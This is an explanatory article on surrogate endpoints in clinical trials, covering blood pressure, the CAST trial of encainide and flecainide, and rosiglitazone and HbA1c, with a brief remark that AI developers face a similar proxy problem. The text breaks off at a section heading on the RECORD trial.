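# Surrogate endpoints in medicine: treatments that improved a health marker and harmed patients, and the lessons for AI

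## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why is one used?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based 45 percent of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Surrogates often work, but in several well-documented cases, treatments that improved the measurement left patients no better off or killed them. Developers of AI systems make a similar substitution when they train a system to raise a score that stands in for health, so the medical evidence is relevant to their work too.

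### What a patient wants from a tablet

Suppose a 64-year-old woman takes two medicines for high blood pressure, but her systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, is still 150 millimeters of mercury (mm Hg). She has no symptoms, but her doctor adds a third medicine, baxdrostat, a tablet that acts against the hormone aldosterone. The FDA approved it on May 18, 2026, after a trial in which it lowered systolic pressure by a further 8.7 to 9.8 mm Hg, according to Medical Daily's *First-in-Class Drug Targeting Treatment-Resistant High Blood Pressure Wins FDA Approval* (2026). In November, a European committee recommended it for patients whose pressure stays too high on at least two medicines, according to Reuters' *EU panel backs AstraZeneca hypertension drug baxdrostat* (2026).

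A patient with high blood pressure wants a lower reading because she believes it will reduce her risk of stroke. If her doctor told her that a tablet would lower the reading but leave that risk unchanged, she would have no reason to take it. She would take a tablet that cut the risk, even if it didn't change the reading. Her want for a lower reading is instrumental, meaning that she wants it for what it leads to. A final want, which writers on AI often call a terminal preference, is a want for something for its own sake. Avoiding a stroke is much closer to a final want, though she could still give further reasons for it, such as wanting to go on speaking, walking and living in her own house, before her reasons ran out.

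The statistician Ellenberg (1993) wrote in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering a raised blood pressure brings no immediate benefit in itself and doesn't improve physical functioning or other aspects of quality of life. It matters because it reduces later heart attacks and strokes. Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, accordingly advise doctors to talk to patients more about their cardiovascular risk and less about the blood pressure reading.

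### Clinical endpoints, markers and surrogates

The *Glossary* (2016) from the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) defines a clinical outcome as one that describes or reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives." An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that investigators analyze to answer a trial's question. A clinical endpoint is therefore a clinical outcome in a form that investigators can count or measure, such as a death, a first stroke, a patient's rating of her own pain, or the time she needs to walk 25 feet.

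A marker, or biomarker, is a measurable characteristic of the body that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. The glossary's definition excludes measures of how someone feels, functions or survives. A pain score is therefore a clinical endpoint, while a blood pressure reading is a marker, despite being more exact. A heart attack is a clinical event even though doctors use an electrocardiogram and a blood test to confirm it.

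A surrogate endpoint is a marker that investigators use in a trial as a substitute for the clinical endpoint, in the expectation that it will predict the clinical benefit or harm. US law, which the FDA quotes in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, calls it a marker that is "not itself a direct measurement of clinical benefit" and that either predicts such benefit or is reasonably likely to. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2020), in *Can measurements show if a treatment works?*, gives these familiar pairs:

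| Surrogate endpoint | Clinical endpoint it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Stroke |
| Cholesterol level | Heart attack |
| Bone density | Bone fracture |
| Irregular heartbeat | Sudden cardiac death |
| Tumor response | Death, quality of life |

Doctors also use markers for diagnosis and monitoring, where the marker doesn't stand in for another outcome. They diagnose hypertension from high blood pressure readings and use later readings to check whether the dose is working. A person with type 1 diabetes checks her blood sugar every day to set her insulin. For these purposes, the marker only has to describe the patient's present state accurately. When a marker is used as a surrogate, a treatment's effect on the marker must also predict its effect on how long or how well the patient lives.

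A marker can help doctors guide a patient's care yet be a poor measure of a treatment's benefit in a trial. In HIV infection, the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts how patients will fare, and in the early 1990s doctors often used it to decide when to change a patient's therapy. However, Ellenberg pointed to a large placebo-controlled trial in infected people without symptoms, in which the drug zidovudine changed the CD4 count but did not affect disease progression or mortality.

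### How to read a trial result

In a randomized trial, patients are assigned to treatments at random. If doctors chose who received a new drug, they might pick their sickest patients, or their fittest, and a later difference in deaths could come from that choice instead of the drug. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference at the end comes from the treatment or from luck. The comparison group often takes a placebo, a tablet that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Patients and doctors then do not know who is taking the drug, so they cannot behave differently because of it.

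A single trial seldom has enough strokes or deaths to give a precise answer, so researchers pool several trials in a meta-analysis. Adler and colleagues pooled 48 randomized trials of blood pressure drugs, with 344,716 participants and a median follow-up of just over four years. They had data on each participant, whereas many meta-analyses have only the published totals.

The results are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a ratio above 1 means more events under treatment. Among people with no earlier cardiovascular disease, each 5 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure went with a hazard ratio of 0.91 for major cardiovascular events (strokes, heart attacks and other ischemic heart disease, and serious heart failure), which is a rate about 9 percent lower. The ratio alone does not show how common the events are,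 because halving a risk of 40 in 100 gives much the same ratio as halving a risk of 2 in 1,000.

Researchers report each estimate with a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The method used for a 95 percent interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval for the 0.91 estimate ran from 0.89 to 0.94. When the interval for a hazard ratio includes 1, the data have not ruled out that the treatment has no effect. *Pharmacological blood-pressure lowering for the prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Zeng, Bidel and colleagues, 2026) reported such a result for people with both chronic kidney disease and diabetes. The hazard ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.02, which is consistent with anything from a 10 percent reduction in events to a 2 percent increase.

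### Why researchers accept a substitute

The main attraction of a surrogate is arithmetical. Suppose that a drug cuts deaths over the course of a trial from 10 percent to 8 percent. To work out how many patients they need, researchers fix two error rates in advance. They typically accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect where none exists, and they ask for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of patients in each of two equal groups is then approximately

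n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two error rates, and d is the treatment effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another.

When the outcome is death, each patient counts as 1 if she dies and 0 if she survives. The effect is 0.02, and at these death rates the standard deviation is about 0.286, so d is roughly 0.07. That gives about 3,200 patients per group. If the same drug moves a marker by half a standard deviation, d is 0.5, and 15.7 divided by 0.25 gives 63 patients per group. The trial then needs 126 patients in total instead of about 6,400. In the trials that Adler and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation of systolic pressure was about 20 mm Hg, so half a standard deviation is about 10 mm Hg, close to what baxdrostat achieved.

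The gap is so wide because about nine in ten patients in the mortality trial survive whichever tablet they take, so most of them provide little information about whether the drug works. In the blood pressure trial, every participant has a reading that can change. Blood pressure also responds sooner, so a trial can quickly show that a drug lowers it but may need years to show fewer heart attacks. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) lists the same burdens of large samples, long follow-up and high cost.

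Besides saving money, a surrogate can bring a drug years earlier to patients who have a serious disease and no treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) observes that where effective drugs already exist, it would be unethical to give half the participants a placebo and wait for strokes. In cancer research, Ellenberg adds, survival comparisons become less clear if many participants will die of something else or go on to other therapies when the first one fails. An earlier endpoint may then measure the treatment's effect more precisely.

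But a trial just large enough to establish an effect on the marker is far too small to show whether the drug kills people. In a group of 63 patients with a 10 percent risk of death, researchers can expect about six deaths. If the drug doubled that risk to 20 percent, a trial of this size would, by the same formula, miss the harm about two times in three, even if it ran as long as the mortality trial. A blood pressure trial usually ends much sooner, so even fewer patients die during it.

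### Blood pressure, a surrogate that has served well

Surrogates can still be worth using, and blood pressure is a well-supported example. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) reports that researchers regard it as the closest thing to a gold standard surrogate. The FDA accepts it as a basis for full approval of hypertension drugs, regardless of their mechanism of action.

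The evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint is unusually extensive. In the 48 trials that Adler and colleagues pooled, a 5 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure reduced major cardiovascular events by about 10 percent. Strokes and heart failure each fell by 13 percent, ischemic heart disease by 8 percent and cardiovascular deaths by 5 percent. Trials that lowered pressure more also reduced events more. The drugs came from several classes that act in different ways, so this pattern is good reason to think that the fall in pressure itself accounts for much of the benefit. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues found nearly the same effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.90 per 5 mm Hg in people without kidney disease and 0.91 in people with it. They drew on the same collection of trials, however, so their result does more to extend the earlier finding to new groups of patients than to confirm it.

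Trials that compared blood pressure targets provide a more independent check. The American College of Cardiology's *Intensive BP Control Provides Net Benefit* (2025) summarizes an analysis by Xiaofan Guo and colleagues of six such trials, with 80,220 participants. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 or 130 in one group and mostly below 140 or 150 in the other. Over a median of 3.2 years, 5.3 percent of the intensively treated group had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death, compared with 7.1 percent of the other group. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.87. Gao and Ji (2026), in *Effect of intensive versus standard blood pressure control on cardiovascular outcomes*, pooled 31 trials, including those six, and found 24 percent fewer strokes and 13 percent fewer deaths under the lower targets.

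Even so, blood pressure predicts some outcomes better than others. Lassere and colleagues used 18 earlier trials to calculate how far systolic pressure would have to fall in a new trial before one could confidently predict fewer strokes. The threshold was 7.1 mm Hg, and baxdrostat lowers systolic pressure by more than that. The researchers could not calculate a threshold for deaths from the data. However, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, reproduces a justification based on a later and larger body of evidence, 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which deaths also fell in proportion to blood pressure.

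The reading also leaves out the harm from treatment. In the six trials that Guo's team analyzed, intensive treatment lowered the share of patients with cardiovascular disease by 1.73 percentage points and raised the share with adverse events, such as fainting and abnormally low pressure, by 1.82 points. The team still found a net benefit after weighting the two kinds of event, which it could do only because the trials had recorded both.

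### The inference behind every surrogate

Anyone who relies on a surrogate reasons in three steps:

1. Patients with a worse marker have worse outcomes.
2. The treatment improves the marker.
3. Therefore the treatment improves the outcome.

Mike Lauer, a cardiologist, explains this reasoning in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). His example is the drugs that doctors gave heart attack survivors in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats. In a trial called CAST, these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

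The conclusion does not follow from the two premises. The first premise compares different people, while the conclusion is about what happens to the same people when a doctor intervenes. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but bleaching the fingers would not prevent it. The argument also needs the premise that when this treatment changes the marker, the outcome changes with it. For that reason, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group treats a correlation between marker and outcome as necessary but not sufficient. It generally also wants a clear biological mechanism and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which the effect on the marker predicted the effect on the outcome.

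Those trials tested other drugs, not the woman's new tablet, baxdrostat. If the average relation that Adler and colleagues found holds for baxdrostat, a fall of 9 mm Hg should cut her risk of a major cardiovascular event by about 17 percent (0.90 raised to the power 9/5 is 0.83). But baxdrostat is the first drug of its class, and Ellenberg warned that a surrogate that works for one class of treatments may not work for another with a different mechanism. The estimate is still a prediction based on her blood pressure, but blood pressure has been a reliable surrogate across enough drug classes that her doctor can reasonably act on it.

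## What happened when drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats?

Doctors trust blood pressure as a marker because dozens of trials counted strokes and deaths as well as measuring blood pressure. In the 1980s, cardiologists trusted the number of extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, but without such trials. These ventricular premature beats start early, in the heart's lower chambers, and many patients never notice them. Patients with frequent extra beats had a fourfold higher death rate, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Many died suddenly, when the heart's rhythm broke down. New drugs could remove the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent these deaths.

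### A treatment in wide use before anyone had tested it

Flecainide reached the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. Both suppressed extra beats more effectively than older drugs, and patients tolerated them better. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes a large marketing campaign in which journal advertisements played down the drugs' known ability to provoke abnormal rhythms. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. In a survey of US cardiologists from this period, only a quarter of those contacted replied, and about half of those who did said they gave some type of rhythm drug to heart attack survivors with extra beats and few or no symptoms.

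A few doctors wanted a trial with a placebo group. Mike Lauer recalls in his article for NIH that many others thought this would be unethical, because it would deny half the patients a treatment they thought obviously worked. Their objection assumed that the drugs prevented deaths, which nobody had shown. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a 1983 systematic review of the existing trials found no evidence that rhythm drugs reduced death rates. Believers in the drugs could reply that most of those trials were small, had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and might have used the wrong drugs or doses. The placebo trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, lists these weaknesses as reasons for a better trial.

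A research team in Nottingham, England, had already misjudged two heart treatments by focusing on arrhythmias. John Hampton, a cardiologist on the team, describes both cases in the James Lind Library's *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015). The team lost interest in beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, when it found that they had little effect on arrhythmias after a heart attack. Other researchers later showed that beta blockers save lives. After beta blockers, the team tested lorcainide, a drug of the same class as flecainide, giving it to 48 patients and a placebo to 47. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but nine patients on it died, compared with one on placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, a gap that wide would arise in fewer than 2 such trials in 100. Because the team had set out to measure arrhythmias, it attributed the deaths to chance. Several journals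 rejected the report, which did not appear until 1993.

### The pilot study

In 1982, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a part of NIH, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study to find out whether a large trial was feasible and which drugs it should test. The researchers gave 502 heart attack survivors one of four drugs or a placebo for a year. They counted a treatment as effective if it removed more than 70 percent of a patient's extra beats and more than 90 percent of the runs in which several came together. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) gives these success rates:

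| Treatment | Patients whose extra beats it suppressed |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | 83% |
| Encainide | 70% |
| Moricizine | 66% |
| Imipramine | 52% |
| Placebo | 37% |

The placebo succeeded in more than a third of patients because extra beats come and go by themselves, so a useless tablet would have seemed to work in many people. In the placebo group, 19 percent of patients died, developed heart failure or had a worse arrhythmia within the year. A doctor could easily have blamed those events on a drug if the patients had been taking one. Patients on encainide and flecainide had fewer adverse effects than patients on placebo.

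The researchers dropped imipramine and continued with the other three drugs. With about 100 patients per group, the pilot study was too small to show whether any of them affected survival.

### How the trial worked

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centers, with a target of 4,400. Participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder but few or no symptoms from them.

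Each patient first went through an open-label phase, in which both patient and doctor knew which drug the patient was taking. The doctors tried one or more of the three drugs until one removed at least 80 percent of the extra beats. Patients left the study if no drug achieved this, if their arrhythmia got worse, or if they could not tolerate the treatment. The investigators then randomly assigned each remaining patient to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. According to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the first phase by March 30, 1989, and 1,727 of them (75 percent) had been randomized. Only 272 of these were assigned to moricizine or its placebo, because moricizine suppressed extra beats less well than the other two drugs.

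This design favored the drugs, because everyone in the main trial had already taken and tolerated a drug that reduced their extra heartbeats. If removing extra beats prevented sudden death, the benefit should have appeared in these patients.

The investigators' statistical plan reflected their confidence. They chose a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, partly because they thought no monitoring board would let a trial continue long enough to prove harm. A monitoring board is an independent group that reviews results during a trial and can recommend stopping it. At its first meeting, in March 1987, the CAST board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned. It also set an advisory boundary for harm, a level of excess deaths on the drugs at which it would consider stopping the trial. DeMets and Friedman write that the board did not expect to need this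 boundary.

### The board stops two drugs

The board first saw deaths by treatment group in September 1988, under the coded labels Drug X and Drug Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The gap was wide enough to cross the boundary for harm, but the 22 deaths were only about 5 percent of the number the investigators expected over the whole trial, so the board chose to wait and not to learn which group was which. Staff later collected missing reports from the clinics, which changed the count for that date to 10 against 22, a gap that would not have crossed the boundary.

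By late January 1989, the difference had grown. The board learned on March 2 that the excess deaths were among patients on the active drugs. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. By the time it met on April 16 and 17, these checks had confirmed the result. There had been 33 sudden deaths among patients on encainide or flecainide, compared with 9 among those on placebo. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo. The board recommended that the investigators stop both drugs, when only about 15 percent of the expected events had occurred.

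The institute announced the finding within days, and many doctors learned of it from newspapers or from frightened patients. Maloney reports that the doctors were angry, but also that officials defended the decision by arguing that alerting doctors first would have taken several months and more patients might have died.

### How many patients died in CAST

The final analysis covers 1,498 patients over an average of 10 months. Of the 755 who took encainide or flecainide, 63 (8.3 percent) died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 (3.5 percent) of the 743 on placebo. The risk was 2.4 times as high on the drugs, or one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 people treated. If the drugs made no difference, a gap this large would arise about once in 10,000 trials.

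| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problem | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In CAST, 56 patients on the drugs died, against 25 on placebo, a ratio of 2.2 and about four extra deaths per 100 patients. Summaries usually report 63 deaths and 26, but DeMets and Friedman's breakdown shows that those totals include seven patients on the drugs and one on placebo whom doctors revived.

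The drugs did the most harm by increasing deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, which doctors had expected them to prevent. These were 2.6 times as frequent as on placebo. Most of the other heart deaths followed a new heart attack that left the heart unable to pump enough blood. But the drug and placebo groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) and nonfatal heart attacks, so a doctor watching for milder signs of trouble would have seen nothing unusual.

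Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths either. After one year, 95 percent of placebo patients and 90 percent of patients on active drugs were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. A doctor with 20 such patients would on average have lost two in a year instead of one, and some deaths were expected after a heart attack. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the manufacturers' records covered more than 3,000 patients and contained no sign of the danger, whereas CAST revealed it with about 730 patients on the drugs. CAST could do so because it had a randomized placebo group.

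### Moricizine and CAST-II

The board let the moricizine comparison continue. Moricizine differed pharmacologically from the other two drugs, and early results slightly favored it over placebo. The new phase, CAST-II, allowed a higher dose and enrolled higher-risk patients, who had weaker hearts and had all had a heart attack within the previous 90 days, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

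In the open-label phase of CAST, everyone took an active drug, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused any of the deaths in those first weeks. DeMets and Friedman write that the death rate in that phase seemed higher than expected. The 63 and 26 events all occurred after randomization, so they exclude anyone whom the drugs killed earlier. The investigators corrected this design flaw in CAST-II by comparing moricizine with placebo or no treatment from the first day.

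In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine (2.6 percent) died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 (0.5 percent) in the comparison group. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, a difference that chance could easily explain. The investigators estimated that continuing the trial had less than an 8 percent chance of showing a survival benefit, and they stopped it in the summer of 1991.

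### How the drugs could provoke fatal rhythms

When the investigators published the final results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, they wrote that they did not know how the drugs had killed people. The leading explanation since then has been that the drugs are dangerous when heart muscle is short of blood, a condition called ischemia.

Each heartbeat is triggered by a wave of electrical activity that crosses the heart as sodium flows into one cell after another. Encainide and flecainide partly block the channels through which sodium enters, which slows the wave. Healthy muscle still conducts it evenly. In muscle that is damaged or short of blood, the wave may slow so much that it fails to cross a patch of tissue in one direction. It can then travel around the patch, re-enter from the far side and keep circling. The circling wave makes the ventricles beat far too fast, and if it breaks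 up, they quiver without pumping blood. This quivering, called ventricular fibrillation, kills within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm.

Stress hormones may make this worse. *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Packer, Munger and colleagues, 1997) reviews experiments in which these hormones reversed flecainide's slowing effect in normal tissue but strengthened it in damaged tissue. This increases the difference between neighboring areas of muscle and makes a circling wave more likely.

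The patients' records fit this account. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, counted the patients in each group whose first event was a nonfatal heart attack, new or worse angina, or a cardiac death or arrest. The totals were similar, at 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo. But 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal (42 percent), compared with 17 on placebo (13 percent). The drugs apparently did not cause more ischemic episodes, but they made patients much more likely to die in one. The comparison assumes that the fatal and nonfatal events had the same underlying cause, which the researchers could not verify for each patient.

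Two other findings support the role of ischemia:

- **Type of heart attack:** The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients whose earlier attack was of the non-Q-wave type, which often leaves live muscle with a poor blood supply. In patients with the Q-wave type, which tends to leave more scar, they multiplied it by only 1.7, according to *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*.
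- **Experiments in dogs:** During acute ischemia, flecainide provoked arrhythmias, mostly ventricular fibrillation, at concentrations that patients reach in ordinary treatment. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that dogs with healed heart attacks needed concentrations about 20 times higher.

The explanation is still incomplete. Packer and colleagues note that flecainide reliably produced stable abnormal rhythms in animals with earlier heart attacks, but did not always produce fatal ones. If the explanation is broadly right, it shows how the drugs could suppress extra beats and still harm patients. A portable recorder counts extra beats on an ordinary day, but the drugs would have done their harm during an ischemic episode that might come months later.

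### Patients who responded to the drugs were healthier anyway

Patients in the placebo group did unexpectedly well. Pratt and Moye observed that these patients died of arrhythmia about as rarely as heart attack survivors without arrhythmia had in earlier trials. One likely reason is that the open-label phase had kept only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress.

The CAST investigators later tested this idea with data from both trials. They compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41 percent fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia. Those patients were less likely to have had heart failure or an earlier heart attack, but the difference was still 34 percent after adjustment for such factors.

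This helps explain how experienced cardiologists could believe in the drugs. A good response was partly a sign of a healthier heart, and patients with healthier hearts would have outlived the others even without the drug. But a doctor who treated many patients would have seen that those whose extra beats disappeared tended to live longer than those whose extra beats persisted, and would naturally have credited the treatment.

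### How many people did the drugs kill nationally?

In *Deadly Medicine* (1995), Thomas Moore argued that drugs for irregular heartbeats had caused a national disaster. He claimed they killed tens of thousands of people, according to a summary by IRE (1995), an association of investigative journalists. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths in the United States every year in the late 1980s, more than all the Americans killed in action in the Vietnam War.

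A rough calculation from CAST gives a smaller number. Four extra deaths per 100 patients in 10 months is about five per 100 in a year. If all 200,000 Americans on encainide or flecainide had faced that risk, the drugs would have killed about 10,000 people a year. But many had never had a heart attack and took the drugs for other rhythm problems. If half resembled the CAST patients and the rest came to no harm, the figure falls to about 5,000. An estimate of tens of thousands a year requires assuming that older rhythm drugs were also killing people, which CAST did not test.

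Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for the deaths in national statistics. They fitted a straight line to US death rates from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991 and found that the rate did not rise above the line when sales of the new drugs were high. The rate was 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, before flecainide came on the market; 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak; and 103 in 1990, after sales had fallen by 75 percent. The researchers concluded that the data easily ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

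This is good evidence against a sudden wave of extra deaths on the scale that Moore alleged, but it has limits. Total sales of this broad class of rhythm drugs were falling slightly before CAST, so the new drugs had mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, the switch would have left the national death rate unchanged even though treatment was still killing patients. The fitted line also included the years of heavy use, so it would have partly hidden any gradual increase in deaths. A toll in the low thousands of deaths a year is consistent with both CAST and the national figures, but nobody has measured it directly.

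### What CAST did not show

CAST showed that suppressing extra beats with the three drugs it tested did not protect patients like those in the trial. It did not show that extra beats are harmless, or that removing them by some other means would kill people, because all three drugs also act on the heart in other ways. The *Preliminary report* advised against encainide and flecainide for heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms from their arrhythmia, and stated that it was not known whether the results applied to anyone else. The FDA continued to allow both drugs for immediately life-threatening rhythms.

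Medical guidelines later warned against flecainide in almost all structural heart disease, including thickened or weakened heart muscle in people who had never had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that CAST cannot support so broad a rule. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack, and that only 19 percent had had a blocked artery widened and another 19 percent had had bypass surgery. Patients today more often have the blood supply to their heart restored, so their risk may be lower. Still, these objections show only that the wider warning lacks direct evidence. Researchers would need a trial that counts deaths to establish that flecainide is safe in such patients.

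*Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* explains that guidelines still accept flecainide for people without ischemic or structural heart disease. Doctors now prescribe it mostly to maintain a normal rhythm in people prone to atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, according to *Flecainide How and When*. ClinCalc's *Antiarrhythmic Agents* estimates that Americans filled about 2.3 million prescriptions for it in 2024. Atrial fibrillation can cause palpitations and breathlessness, so patients who take flecainide for those symptoms can feel whether it helps.

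## Did lowering blood glucose harm patients with diabetes?

The result of CAST was fairly clear because the trial compared a few similar drugs with a placebo. The evidence on blood glucose is harder to interpret, partly because people tend to merge two questions. One is whether the glucose-lowering drug rosiglitazone harmed the patients who took it. The other is whether doctors harm patients by aiming for a very low glucose level, whichever drugs they use. These questions need separate answers because a drug can be dangerous for reasons unrelated to glucose, and a very low target can be dangerous even if each drug is safe at its usual dose.

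### What HbA1c predicts

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to the hormone insulin, and glucose builds up in the blood. Doctors track it with HbA1c (glycated hemoglobin), a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. A normal result is below 6 percent.

Over years, high blood glucose damages the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys. In draft guidance from February 2008, the FDA called HbA1c a "well-validated surrogate" for these microvascular complications and for the short-term effects of high glucose. That description did not include heart attacks and strokes, which involve larger vessels. Yet cardiovascular disease causes more than 65 percent of deaths in people with diabetes, according to *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007).

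Doctors had reason to hope that lowering glucose would prevent those deaths too. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, cite studies in which each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with 18 percent more cardiovascular events and a 12 to 14 percent higher risk of death. But those studies, like the studies of extra heartbeats, compared different people and did not test whether treatment helped.

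### Rosiglitazone and the 2007 meta-analysis

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, makes tissues more sensitive to insulin by activating a receptor in the cell nucleus. That receptor controls dozens of genes, so the drug has many effects besides lowering glucose. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it reduced blood glucose and HbA1c. The trials behind the approval were too small to show whether it prevented heart attacks or any other complication of diabetes.

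There were early signs that the drug might harm patients. Its label reported that LDL cholesterol, the kind that doctors try to lower, rose by 18.6 percent in patients who took the higher dose for 26 weeks. In 2001 and 2006, the FDA warned about heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly. Sales still reached about $3.3 billion in 2006, according to Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*.

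Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleague Kathy Wolski then pooled the publicly available trials. They screened 116 and found 42 that had a randomized comparison group, lasted more than 24 weeks and recorded at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. Some patients in the comparison groups took a placebo and others took older diabetes drugs.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event (the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not) in two groups. For rare events, an odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the risks. The odds ratio for a heart attack on rosiglitazone was 1.43 (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). If the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 3 of 100 such analyses (P=0.03). The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74),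 just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P=0.06). For death from any cause it was 1.18, a difference that could easily arise by chance (P=0.24).

### Why statisticians disagreed about the same trials

These estimates rest on few events. The trials recorded 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients assigned to rosiglitazone (0.55 percent) and 72 among 12,283 comparison patients (0.59 percent). The lower rate for rosiglitazone is misleading because it comes from adding the trials together, and they divided patients unequally between the groups. The smaller company trials put far more patients on rosiglitazone than on the alternative, while a large trial called ADOPT put 1,456 patients on rosiglitazone and 2,895 on other drugs. A trial with a large comparison group and a high rate of heart attacks adds many heart attacks to the comparison total even if the drug has no effect.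 Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only within each trial and then averaged the results.

That average depends on how researchers handle trials with no events. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* (2026) describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials. In 15 of them, no patient had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21, events occurred in only one of the groups being compared.

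Suppose that one of 200 patients on the drug has a heart attack, and none of 100 comparison patients does. Calculating the odds ratio then requires dividing by zero. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.5. Another correction, which allows for the unequal size of the groups, gives about 2.5. Neither correction is wrong. The choice hardly matters for one such trial, but when many trials are like this, it can determine whether the pooled result is statistically significant. Nissen and Wolski used a method that needs no such correction, but it works best when the groups are about equal in size. They also left out trials without events.

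*Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks lost statistical significance when other researchers applied different corrections. Friedrich and colleagues also reanalyzed the trials by several methods in *Rosiglitazone*. Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke replied that the estimated increase in heart attacks was similar across methods. These points can both be true because the estimates mostly suggested harm, but there were too few events to establish it.

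Nissen and Wolski acknowledged more basic weaknesses. Most of the trials were short, and their investigators had not set out to study the heart. In most, no independent committee had checked the reported heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski also had to rely on published summaries, so they called for access to the patient records and for a large trial designed to answer the question.

### RECORD and the restrictions on the drug

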